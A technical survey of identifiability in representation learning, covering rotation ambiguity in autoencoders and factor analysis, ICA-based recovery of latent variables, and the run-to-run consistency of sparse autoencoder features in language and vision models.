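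A common penalty on the sum of squared weights removes part of this freedom. With one latent unit, an encoder weight of 10 and a decoder weight of 0.1 rebuild the data as well as two weights of 1, but the squares sum to 100.01 in the first case and 2 in the second. With more units, the penalty rules out stretching but not rotation, because rotating a matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged. Kunin and colleagues prove that the encoder then becomes the transpose of the decoder, and that the remaining ambiguity is an orthogonal transformation. A researcher can calculate the principal directions from the trained decoder, but the units may still hold any rotated mixture of them. The penalty also makes the model drop any direction whose squared singular value in the data is smaller than the penalty's weight.

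*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) also removes the rotation, by penalising each latent unit by a different amount. The loss is lowest when the unit with the smallest penalty encodes the most variable direction, the unit with the next smallest penalty encodes the next most variable direction, and so on, so each unit encodes one principal component. But principal components can mix objects, as they did for the cup and the knife when their positions tended to move together.

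Statisticians encountered the rotation problem in factor analysis long before autoencoders existed. They model observed variables as x = Af + n, where f is a list of uncorrelated Gaussian factors with variance 1 and n is noise. A psychologist might explain test scores by a verbal factor v and a spatial factor s. A colleague could instead use a "general ability" factor, (v + s)/√2, and a "verbal rather than spatial ability" factor, (v − s)/√2, and predict exactly the same distribution of scores.

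Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain this by counting. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, and there are too few covariances to solve for A. With ten tests, ten factors and no noise, the data give 55 variances and covariances, but A has 100 entries. The difference, 45, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

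### What a flexible decoder can absorb

Nonlinear autoencoders have more freedom. If f is the encoder, g the decoder and φ any smooth invertible map, then the encoder φ∘f and the decoder g∘φ⁻¹ rebuild the same pictures as f and g. If the networks can compute this second pair too, reconstruction leaves the worst kind of ambiguity, because φ can bend straight lines. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* that, as a result, the variables that matter for a task can stay mixed with those that don't, even with infinite data.

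A natural remedy is to require the latent units to be statistically independent. This works for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian variables, but a construction Darmois published in 1952 shows that it fails for nonlinear ones. For example, a child's height depends on age, but the child's height percentile among children of the same age does not, because the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every age. Age and height percentile are therefore independent, and together they contain the same information as age and height.

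The same trick works whatever we choose as the first variable. For the cup and the knife, we could start with c + k, then take the percentile of c among scenes with the same c + k. These two variables are independent, although both mix the objects. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, used such constructions to show that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing function is unrestricted. They also found that in two dimensions, under further assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles locally.

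Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a non-uniqueness result for disentangled representations in machine learning, where changing a single true variable changes a single latent unit. They showed that, for any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere.

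For a cup and a knife whose positions are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the construction has three steps.

1. Convert each position to a Gaussian scale. For example, 0.9 becomes 1.28, because a standard Gaussian variable is below 1.28 90% of the time.
2. Apply an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. The results are still two independent standard Gaussian variables.
3. Convert each result back to the range from 0 to 1.

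If the matrix in step 2 turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), a scene with the cup at 0.9 and the knife at 0.5 becomes (0.82, 0.82). If only the knife moves, to 0.9, the new values are (0.97, 0.50), so both units change. Yet over all scenes, the two units are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, just like the true positions. An ordinary rotation would be detectable because it would turn the square of possible scenes, but this map sends the square exactly onto itself.

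A decoder that first undoes the map produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. Nobody can tell from the pictures alone which pair of variables generated them, and a representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, and that some models may naturally converge to the right variables. But such convergence requires assumptions about both the model and the data that the pictures alone can't confirm.

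### What a Gaussian prior removes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each picture as a probability distribution over latent vectors. Its training loss penalises distributions that depart from a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates.

Matching the overall distribution of latent vectors to a round Gaussian prior fixes their centre and scale and rules out any warping that would change that distribution. As in factor analysis, it doesn't rule out rotation, because the Gaussian density depends only on distance from the centre. It also allows some nonlinear changes, such as a swirl that turns outer points further than inner ones, because the swirl preserves areas and each point's distance from the centre.

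The usual encoder gives each latent unit a separate variance and treats the units' errors as uncorrelated. If a picture shows the cup clearly and the knife only dimly, rotating the units would correlate their errors, which this encoder can't represent. Training may therefore favour certain axes, but these need not correspond to separate objects.

Locatello and colleagues tested how well such preferences work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE variants designed for disentanglement, seven data sets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out well-disentangled models without the true labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on other data sets.

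Stronger penalties generally made latent vectors sampled from the encoder less correlated, as intended. But the mean vectors, which researchers usually take as the representation, generally became more correlated, except with one method.

### Decoders that barely distort distances

In the impossibility results, the decoder can be any smooth invertible map. Nelson and colleagues instead limit how much the decoder can distort distances. They call a decoder locally (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz if, for nearby latent vectors, the distance between the outputs is between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L times the distance between the latent vectors. With L = 0.01, distances change by at most about 1%. With L = 0.5, they can shrink by up to a third or grow by up to half.

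Their Theorem 1 assumes that every training run that reaches the minimum loss computes the same outputs. It also assumes that the decoder is smooth and never gives two latent vectors the same output, and that the latent vectors fill a convex region, one without gaps or dents. Then some rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift) brings one run's latent vectors to within

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ

of another's. Here Δ is the diameter of the latent region, and c depends only on the number of latent units.

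The proof joins the two runs together.

1. Both decoders, g and g′, give the same output for each picture. So T = g′⁻¹∘g converts the first run's latent vector for any picture into the second's.
2. Each decoder stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. T goes forwards through one and backwards through the other, so its factor is at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L².
3. Across a region of diameter Δ, T therefore changes no distance by more than (2L + L²)Δ.
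4. A theorem in geometry states that a map that changes distances so little stays within c√(2L + L²)Δ of one that preserves them exactly. Maps that preserve distances exactly are rigid motions.

If L = 0, the bound is zero and the representations can differ only by a rigid motion. Because of the square root, the bound grows quickly as L rises above zero. The factor √(2L + L²) is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 1.12 for L = 0.5. Nelson and colleagues calculate that the constant c is about 18.8 for three latent units, which gives bounds of 2.7Δ and 21Δ. Since Δ is already the greatest distance between any two latent vectors, these bounds are almost uninformative. With three units, the bound is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014. The theorem explains why decoders that preserve distances should give similar representations, but for realistic decoders, only experiments can show how similar they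 are.

Nelson and colleagues also apply Theorem 1 to the intermediate layers of language models, whereas earlier results covered only the last hidden vector. They treat the layers between the chosen layer and the last hidden vector as the decoder. This step has a gap, because the last hidden vectors of two models agree only up to an invertible matrix, which could also stretch distances. To close it, we could require the distance condition to hold from the chosen layer to the log probabilities, which do agree.

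### From a rotation to separate axes

After a rigid motion, every unit can still mix the variables for the cup and the knife. Independent component analysis (ICA) can remove this mixing if the latent variables are independent and not Gaussian. It first whitens the units, which reduces any invertible mixing matrix to an orthogonal one, and then looks for the rotation that makes the units as non-Gaussian as possible.

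This works because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for one spread evenly over an interval. If the cup and knife positions are independent, evenly spread and scaled to variance 1, the mixture c·cos θ + k·sin θ has an excess kurtosis of −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is −1.2 when the mixture contains only one object and −0.6 when it contains both equally, so the axes are where it is most negative. If both positions are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle and can't be used to find the axes.

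Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that no other test of independence could do better for Gaussian variables. In two dimensions, let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the two variables' densities, and rotate the variables by θ. If the rotated variables are independent, their log density is a sum of one function of each, so its mixed second derivative is zero. That derivative is

sin θ cos θ (ℓ₂″ − ℓ₁″).

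It vanishes everywhere only if sin θ cos θ = 0, which gives a signed permutation, or if ℓ₁″ and ℓ₂″ are the same constant. A constant second derivative means a Gaussian density. One Gaussian variable therefore doesn't prevent identification, but with two, the rotation between them is undetermined. ICA software will still return axes in that case, but they reflect chance variation in the sample and would change with new data.

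Extra evidence can help even then. Suppose the positions are Gaussian, and the variances of the cup's and knife's positions are 4 and 1 in one kitchen but 1 and 4 in another. Then (c + k)/√2 and (c − k)/√2 have a covariance of 1.5 in the first kitchen and −1.5 in the second. Only the unmixed positions are uncorrelated in both. Hyvärinen and colleagues review nonlinear versions of this idea, which use a known label, such as the kitchen, or the order of observations in time. In the simplest of these models, the method may recover only the square of each variable.

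Theorem 2 of Nelson and colleagues shows that ICA is robust to small mismatches between runs. If two runs agree up to an invertible matrix and an error ε, then after whitening and ICA they agree up to a signed permutation and an error of Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ grow as the peak of the ICA objective becomes flatter, so the guarantee weakens as the latent variables become closer to Gaussian. The theorem requires a clear peak but not truly independent variables, and it concerns only agreement between runs.

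Theorem 3 concerns whether an autoencoder's latent units can be matched to the variables that generated the data. It assumes that those variables are independent and non-Gaussian, that a smooth invertible map which barely distorts distances produced the data from them, and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. Under these assumptions, whitening and ICA recover the variables up to a signed permutation and a small error.

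This is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' result, because their map distorts distances severely. When both objects are near 0.99, a small movement of the cup changes the second mixed unit by more than ten times as much. If pictures change in proportion to the true positions, a decoder that used the mixed units would have to undo that stretching, which it can't do if L is small.

Few data sets can meet the condition exactly. Nelson and colleagues show that a white square sliding across a black frame meets it, because equal movements change equal numbers of pixels. If the square's size also varies, the same movement changes more pixels when the square is large. With a fourfold range of widths, the best overall scaling still gives a square-root factor of 1. A knife that can slide completely behind a cup violates the condition altogether, because many knife positions give the same picture.

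### Retrained and pretrained networks

In their first experiment, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders with two latent units on handwritten digits. They controlled distortion through the leak α, the factor by which a leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs. With orthogonal weight matrices and three decoder layers, the distortion factor can't exceed 1/α³, which is 8 for α = 0.5 and 1.37 for α = 0.9. They ran ten seeds at each of six leak values and discarded 11 of the 60 runs for poor reconstruction.

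As the measured distortion fell, the disagreement remaining after the best rigid motion approached zero, as the theorem predicts. However, at α = 1 the whole network is linear and orthogonal, so the theory of linear autoencoders already implies agreement up to a rotation. The main measure of distortion was also an average over sampled points, whereas the theorem depends on the worst point. Using the largest sampled value instead gave a similar pattern.

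They then compared existing networks trained separately on the same data: the language model Pythia-160M, masked autoencoders, and the image classifier ResNet-18. The table gives the average distance between matched representations as a fraction of the latent diameter.

| Pair of networks | Reordering and signs only | ICA, then reordering and signs | Best rigid motion and scale | Best linear map |
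|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The maps in the rigid and linear columns are fitted to matched examples from both networks. ICA works on each network separately, so it is closer to what someone naming the units of a single network could do. It achieves 25% to 59% of the improvement from the best rigid motion, but the remaining errors are large, since typical distances between representations are smaller than the diameter.

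For the masked autoencoders, a linear map fits two to three times better than a rigid motion. Some of this improvement may come from the linear map's greater flexibility, because the researchers fitted and evaluated it on the same data. The better fit also suggests that the networks stretch some directions differently, which a rigid motion can't correct.

### Benchmarks with known variables

Nelson and colleagues tested whether latent units match real variables by using images whose true variables are known, such as an object's colour or the camera's position. They trained ordinary autoencoders, varied only the strength of the weight penalty, and applied ICA to the latent units. The main score, modularity, is 1 if each unit encodes a single true variable.

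| Data set | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | Best of three specialised models | Discrete-latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple rendered shapes) | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

ICA greatly improves the scores on the three rendered data sets, which supports the idea that rotation was a large part of the problem there. It makes almost no difference on the only data set of real photographs. Each ICA score is an average over three models, whose individual scores vary considerably (the standard error is 0.12 on MPI3D and 0.17 on Isaac3D).

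The last column gives scores for QLAE, a model that restricts each latent unit to a limited set of values. Nelson and colleagues report these scores in an appendix, and QLAE equals or beats ICA on all four data sets. Restricting each unit separately distinguishes the axes from other directions in the latent space, much as an elementwise nonlinearity does.

Nelson and colleagues used the true labels to choose the settings for every method, so the scores show the best each method can do. Someone with an unlabelled data set would face the selection problem that Locatello and colleagues found. Nelson and colleagues also skipped whitening here, because the models had twice as many latent units as true variables and whitening would have amplified noise in the unused units.

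*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) shows that standard measures of identifiability are valid only under particular conditions on the data and the encoder. A high score may therefore not show that the latent variables are identified in the sense the corresponding theorem guarantees.

### A microscopy model

The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether editing a gene has changed the cells, but images also differ between plates for technical reasons. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to detect edited cells on some plates and tested them on others. A classifier scores 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect.

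Averaged over the six reported genes, the original representation scored 0.69, whitening raised this to 0.72, and ICA raised it to 0.73. ICA gave the best score for every gene. Applying a random rotation after whitening instead gave an average of 0.70.

The random rotation serves as a control because it preserves all the information in the whitened representation. It hurts the classifiers' performance because they consist of decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. It would have made no difference to a linear probe with unrestricted weights. So the choice of axes can matter in practice even when it doesn't affect what a representation contains. The result shows that ICA's axes are more useful to this kind of classifier, but it doesn't show that each axis corresponds to a biological process, because nobody knew the true biological variables in these images.

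### Which assumptions can be checked

The assumptions behind these theorems differ in how well a researcher can test them on a real model.

| Assumption | What it supports | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs compute the same outputs | Agreement between runs | Compare the outputs of two runs |
| The decoder barely distorts distances | Both kinds of agreement | Measure distortion at many latent vectors |
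| Latent vectors fill a convex region | Both | Look for clusters and gaps |
| ICA has a clear best rotation | Both | Repeat ICA on new samples and from new starting points |
| Reconstruction is perfect | Agreement with the world | Measure the error on new data |
| The true variables are independent, and the data barely distort distances between them | Agreement with the world | Requires separate knowledge of the variables |

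Some of these checks can only expose a failure. Finding one latent vector where the decoder stretches distances tenfold shows that L is at least 9, but finding no such stretching at a thousand vectors doesn't rule it out elsewhere. Other checks will nearly always fail to some degree. For example, masked autoencoders can't reconstruct hidden parts of an image perfectly, so Theorem 3 doesn't cover the microscopy model.

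Gaps between clusters matter because the theorem uses convexity to extend a local condition to the whole region. If pictures of cups and pictures of knives form two separate clusters, one run could rotate the cups but not the knives. Distances within each cluster would be the same in both runs, but no single rigid motion would map one run's clusters onto the other's. Nelson and colleagues tested for this effect by training separate autoencoders for each digit, and found much the same pattern as before.

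The last row of the table is the hardest to check, because the true variables are what the researcher is trying to find. Independent outputs aren't enough to show that ICA has found them, since Darmois's construction produces independent variables from almost any set of variables. Even if every assumption holds, the recovered variables may not be the ones we had names for.

Suppose the person laying the table chooses the centre of a place setting, m, and half the gap between the objects, d, then puts the cup at m − d and the knife at m + d. If m and d are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA should recover them in every run, and this would be the correct result because they are the variables that generated the scenes. No unit would then represent the cup's position, but a linear probe could still compute it by adjusting for the units' scales and signs and subtracting d from m.

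## Whether sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features

ICA returns no more axes than a representation has dimensions, so it can't separate a cup, a knife and a plate that share two units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be able to, because it can have many more latent units than the layer it describes has coordinates. It approximates an activation vector h as a sum of learned directions,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

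in which most of the coefficients are zero. The directions make up a dictionary, D, and the coefficients make up a code, z, which an encoder computes from h. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a feature. If a feature is active mainly on text about Einstein, they might name it "Einstein".

SAEs differ in how they keep the code sparse. A ReLU SAE adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while a TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Most SAEs also hold every direction at length 1. Otherwise, a ReLU SAE could reduce its penalty by lengthening its directions and shrinking its coefficients, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

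### Why sparsity can select axes

Reconstruction alone leaves the axes free to rotate, as in a linear autoencoder, but sparsity can remove this freedom. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and only one is active at a time, with strength 1. With axes along the features, the code is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and its absolute values sum to 1. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, both coordinates have size 0.71 and the sum rises to √2. At an angle θ the sum is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which reaches its minimum of 1 only when each axis lies along a feature. Minimising this sum therefore determines the axes except for their order and signs.

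The result depends on how often the features occur together. When both are active with strength 1, the sum is 2 on the original axes but √2 on the rotated axes, because one rotated axis points in the direction of the combination. If both features are active in more than about 41% of the cases where either is active, the rotated axes have the smaller average sum, and an SAE might learn "cup and knife" as a single feature.

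### When one point has several sparse codes

With more directions than dimensions, even the right dictionary may not determine the code. Take three unit vectors in a plane, d₁, d₂ and d₃, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Since d₂ = d₁ + d₃,

d₁ + d₂ = 2d₁ + d₃.

If the directions stand for a cup, a knife and a plate, the same point could mean a cup with a knife or a strong cup signal with a plate. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly with two active features, so the loss of a TopK SAE with k = 2 is the same for both. A ReLU SAE's penalty is lower for the first code, whose coefficients sum to 2 instead of 3. There would be no ambiguity if only one feature were ever active, because the three directions lie along different lines.

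In general, suppose two codes z and z′ each have at most k active features, and Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, z and z′ are equal. In a plane, any three directions are dependent, which is why the example fails for k = 2.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) calls this uniqueness requirement the spark condition and adapts a theorem showing that it can determine the dictionary as well as the codes. If two dictionaries meet the condition and both exactly reconstruct a suitable set of examples with k active features each, they must be the same up to reordering and scaling. For K features, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set of k·C(K, k)² examples exists, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from K. This is 940,800 examples for 16 features and k = 3, and more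 than 10¹⁹⁰ for 4,096 features and k = 40. Fewer examples might be enough, but the theorem doesn't show this. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result without assuming any probability distribution for the features, though it also requires each input to contain only a few of them.

Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, and then linear independence isn't enough. If two directions are one degree apart, swapping them barely changes the reconstruction. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring, for some δ below 1, that

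(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k nonzero entries. If two codes with k active features both reconstruct h to within ε, then Dz and Dz′ are at most 2ε apart, so the codes themselves are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart.

Low enough overlap between directions guarantees this property. If every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of at most μ in absolute value, then δ is at most (2k − 1)μ. In the plane example μ is 0.5, so this bound is 0.5 for k = 1 but 1.5 for k = 2, which is too large. For k = 40, μ would have to be below 0.013. No dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can achieve that, because some pair must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.03 in absolute value. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that most pairs of directions in standard SAEs are nearly perpendicular, but uniqueness depends on the worst combinations of directions. Testing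 the property directly is impractical because there are too many sets of 80 directions to check.

### Making SAEs more identifiable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply statistical identifiability to SAEs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data give dictionaries and codes that match up to a signed permutation and a small error.

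Their impossibility theorem shows why the codes must match as well as the dictionaries. For k = 2, suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. If coefficients can be negative, either pair can encode every point in the plane. Two runs could therefore learn this same dictionary and produce identical reconstructions, yet never activate the same feature for the same input. The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist, and its construction places every direction in a k-dimensional space, so it doesn't show how often training produces them.

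Nelson and colleagues identify three obstacles in ordinary TopK SAEs and change the model to address each.

- Coefficients can't be negative, so SAEs often learn a direction and its near opposite as separate features. The modified model keeps the k coefficients that are largest in absolute value, whatever their sign.
- Features that are active together may have overlapping directions. The modified model adds a penalty on this overlap.
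- Finding the best sparse code is a hard search problem, but the usual encoder is a single linear map followed by a cut-off. One version of the modified model refines its code in five steps instead.

The overlap penalty comes from a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, which covers only sets of features active in either of two actual inputs. For each set, the penalty takes the matrix of inner products between the features' directions and averages the squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1. Perpendicular directions give a penalty of 0, and two directions at 60 degrees give eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5 and a penalty of 0.25. To keep training fast, the researchers apply the penalty to the 2k features with the largest initial coefficients for each input.

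They prove that, given this weaker property, sufficiently varied data and small reconstruction errors, two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes. For example, when k = 2, inputs with a cup and a knife lie near one plane, inputs with a cup and a plate lie near another, and the two planes meet in a line along the cup's direction. A second SAE that reconstructs the same inputs accurately must have planes in nearly the same positions, so they meet in nearly the same line. The argument fails if the cup always appears with the knife, so the theorem requires pairs of inputs that have only the cup in common.

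While formalising the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found that their assumption about varied coefficients was too weak, so they strengthened it. The theorem also requires a very small reconstruction error. For k = 40 and inputs of length 1, the error can be at most about 0.7% of the input's length, even with the best possible values of the other constants, but in the researchers' trained SAEs it is around 40%. The theorem can therefore guide improvements, but it doesn't guarantee that these SAEs are identifiable.

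On synthetic data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, two runs with all three changes learned almost the same directions. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.999, compared with 0.61 for TopK. The results on real activations were less clear. In the table, code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the dictionaries.

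| Network | SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched directions | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | Signed coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| | Signed, with overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| | Signed, with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 (vision) | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
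| | Signed coefficients | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| | Signed, with overlap penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| | Signed, with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

With 40 active features, an overlap of 0.398 means two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.631 means about 31. On Pythia, signed coefficients account for the whole gain, and the overlap penalty reverses part of it. On DINOv2, the penalty helps. The five-step encoder reconstructs activations best but has the least code overlap, and no version improves on TopK in both reconstruction and overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement between runs is mostly an optimisation problem.

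### How much ordinary SAEs agree

In the TopK results on Pythia, the matched directions look similar but more than a third of the active features differ, so how consistent the SAEs appear depends on the measure. Earlier studies of ordinary SAEs used several other measures, and their conclusions range from pessimistic to encouraging.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the random seed differed. They paired the features one to one to maximise average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of features were shared. The figure was 30% for an SAE with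 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with TopK SAEs on the same language model. Their score of 0.80 is the average cosine similarity of matched directions, not the share of features that match. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53. The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference in results, because about 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest score, used dictionaries half as large and studied a different part of the network.

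#### Dictionary size and rare features

Separate runs generally agree less when the dictionary is larger, as Paulo and Belrose found. Song and colleagues reproduced one likely cause with synthetic data. When they gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones, its best-matching directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but separate runs scored only 0.77 against each other. As in a non-minimal realisation, the data don't determine what the spare units represent. Having too few features also reduces agreement, because each run must leave out some true ones. With 80 features for 800 true ones, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60.

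Rare features are also less consistent. On Pythia, similarity between runs averaged 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common. This matters when looking for an unusual behaviour, because its features might be active on only a few inputs.

#### ReLU and TopK

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and also compared several types of SAE. They checked how often each feature reappeared, counting a match when two decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. JumpReLU, in the last row of the table, gives each feature its own learned threshold.

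| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

TopK SAEs become less stable when more features are active, as we would expect from the conditions for unique codes. More training helps only up to a point, and after 10 billion training tokens about 8% of features in the main setting still hardly ever reappeared.

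The ReLU SAE is more stable but reconstructs less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the opposite, but their ReLU SAEs had many features that were almost never active, and these lowered the average similarity.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a reason why the ReLU penalty can help. In the middle layers of the language models they studied, a few extremely large activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE could represent this direction with one feature or with several slanted features whose sideways parts cancel, and each run may learn different slanted features. In the plane example, the vertical direction equals 0.58d₂ + 0.58d₃. A single vertical feature would need a coefficient of 1, while the coefficients of these two sum to 1.15. The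 ReLU penalty therefore favours the single feature, whereas TopK has no such penalty.

To test this, Delisle and Tan added the ReLU penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them, and checked how many of the top 50 reappeared in another run. This share rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%, so SAEs can become more stable without losing much accuracy. The penalised SAEs still had many slanted features, but separate runs mostly learned the same ones.

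Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable and unstable features and found that the stable ones matter more. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. The relationship reversed only at the very top of their ranking, where the features with the largest effects were the least reproducible.

#### Unstable features in a stable subspace

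Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable SAE features, which don't reappear from run to run, still span largely the same subspace in each run. This subspace has fewer effective dimensions than the span of the stable features. They reproduced this in a synthetic example with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned within the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Researchers can therefore name the plane as a block but not the individual directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

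Matching directions don't guarantee matching behaviour either, since two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) found that in vision models, removing a feature and removing its match had similar effects on the output for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

### Complete and atomic features

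Even if every run gave the same features, a researcher would still have to choose the dictionary's size, and the true number of features is unknown. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). Their GPT-2 SAEs, trained with a penalty on coefficients, were quite reproducible at a fixed size. About 94% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size. Problems appeared when they compared dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features.

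Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by adding features from a larger SAE to it. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the new feature probably duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, and should replace the similar features there instead. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on text where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error differed less, at 2.52 and 2.23, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

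A larger dictionary can instead combine features unnecessarily. Leask and colleagues give the example of three shapes in three colours. A small SAE could learn three colour features and three shape features, and use two at a time. A large one could learn nine combined features, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the coefficients of the separate features sum to 2, while the coefficient of the combined feature is only √2. So the sparsity penalty favours the combined feature even if colour and shape are independent.

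One way to test whether features are combinations of more basic ones is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's dictionary. In one such test, the meta-SAE described each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given explanations of one feature's parts, a language model picked that feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that many features aren't atomic, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts don't fully account for the original features. A network might also use "Einstein" as a unit even though its direction has parts.

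### What a change of coordinates does to an SAE

So far the activations have stayed the same and only the SAE has changed. Now suppose that, as in Cain's experiments, a second network has activations Th and its next layer undoes the invertible matrix T. If the first network has a dictionary D and codes z, the dictionary TD with the same codes would serve for the second. Its squared error, however, is

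‖T(h − Dz)‖² = (h − Dz)ᵀTᵀT(h − Dz).

If T is an orthogonal matrix times a number, all squared errors change by the same factor, so the same features remain best once any sparsity penalty is rescaled to match. If the reconstruction is exact, the error h − Dz is zero and stays zero under any T. Otherwise, T changes how much errors in different directions count relative to one another, and training may lead to different features.

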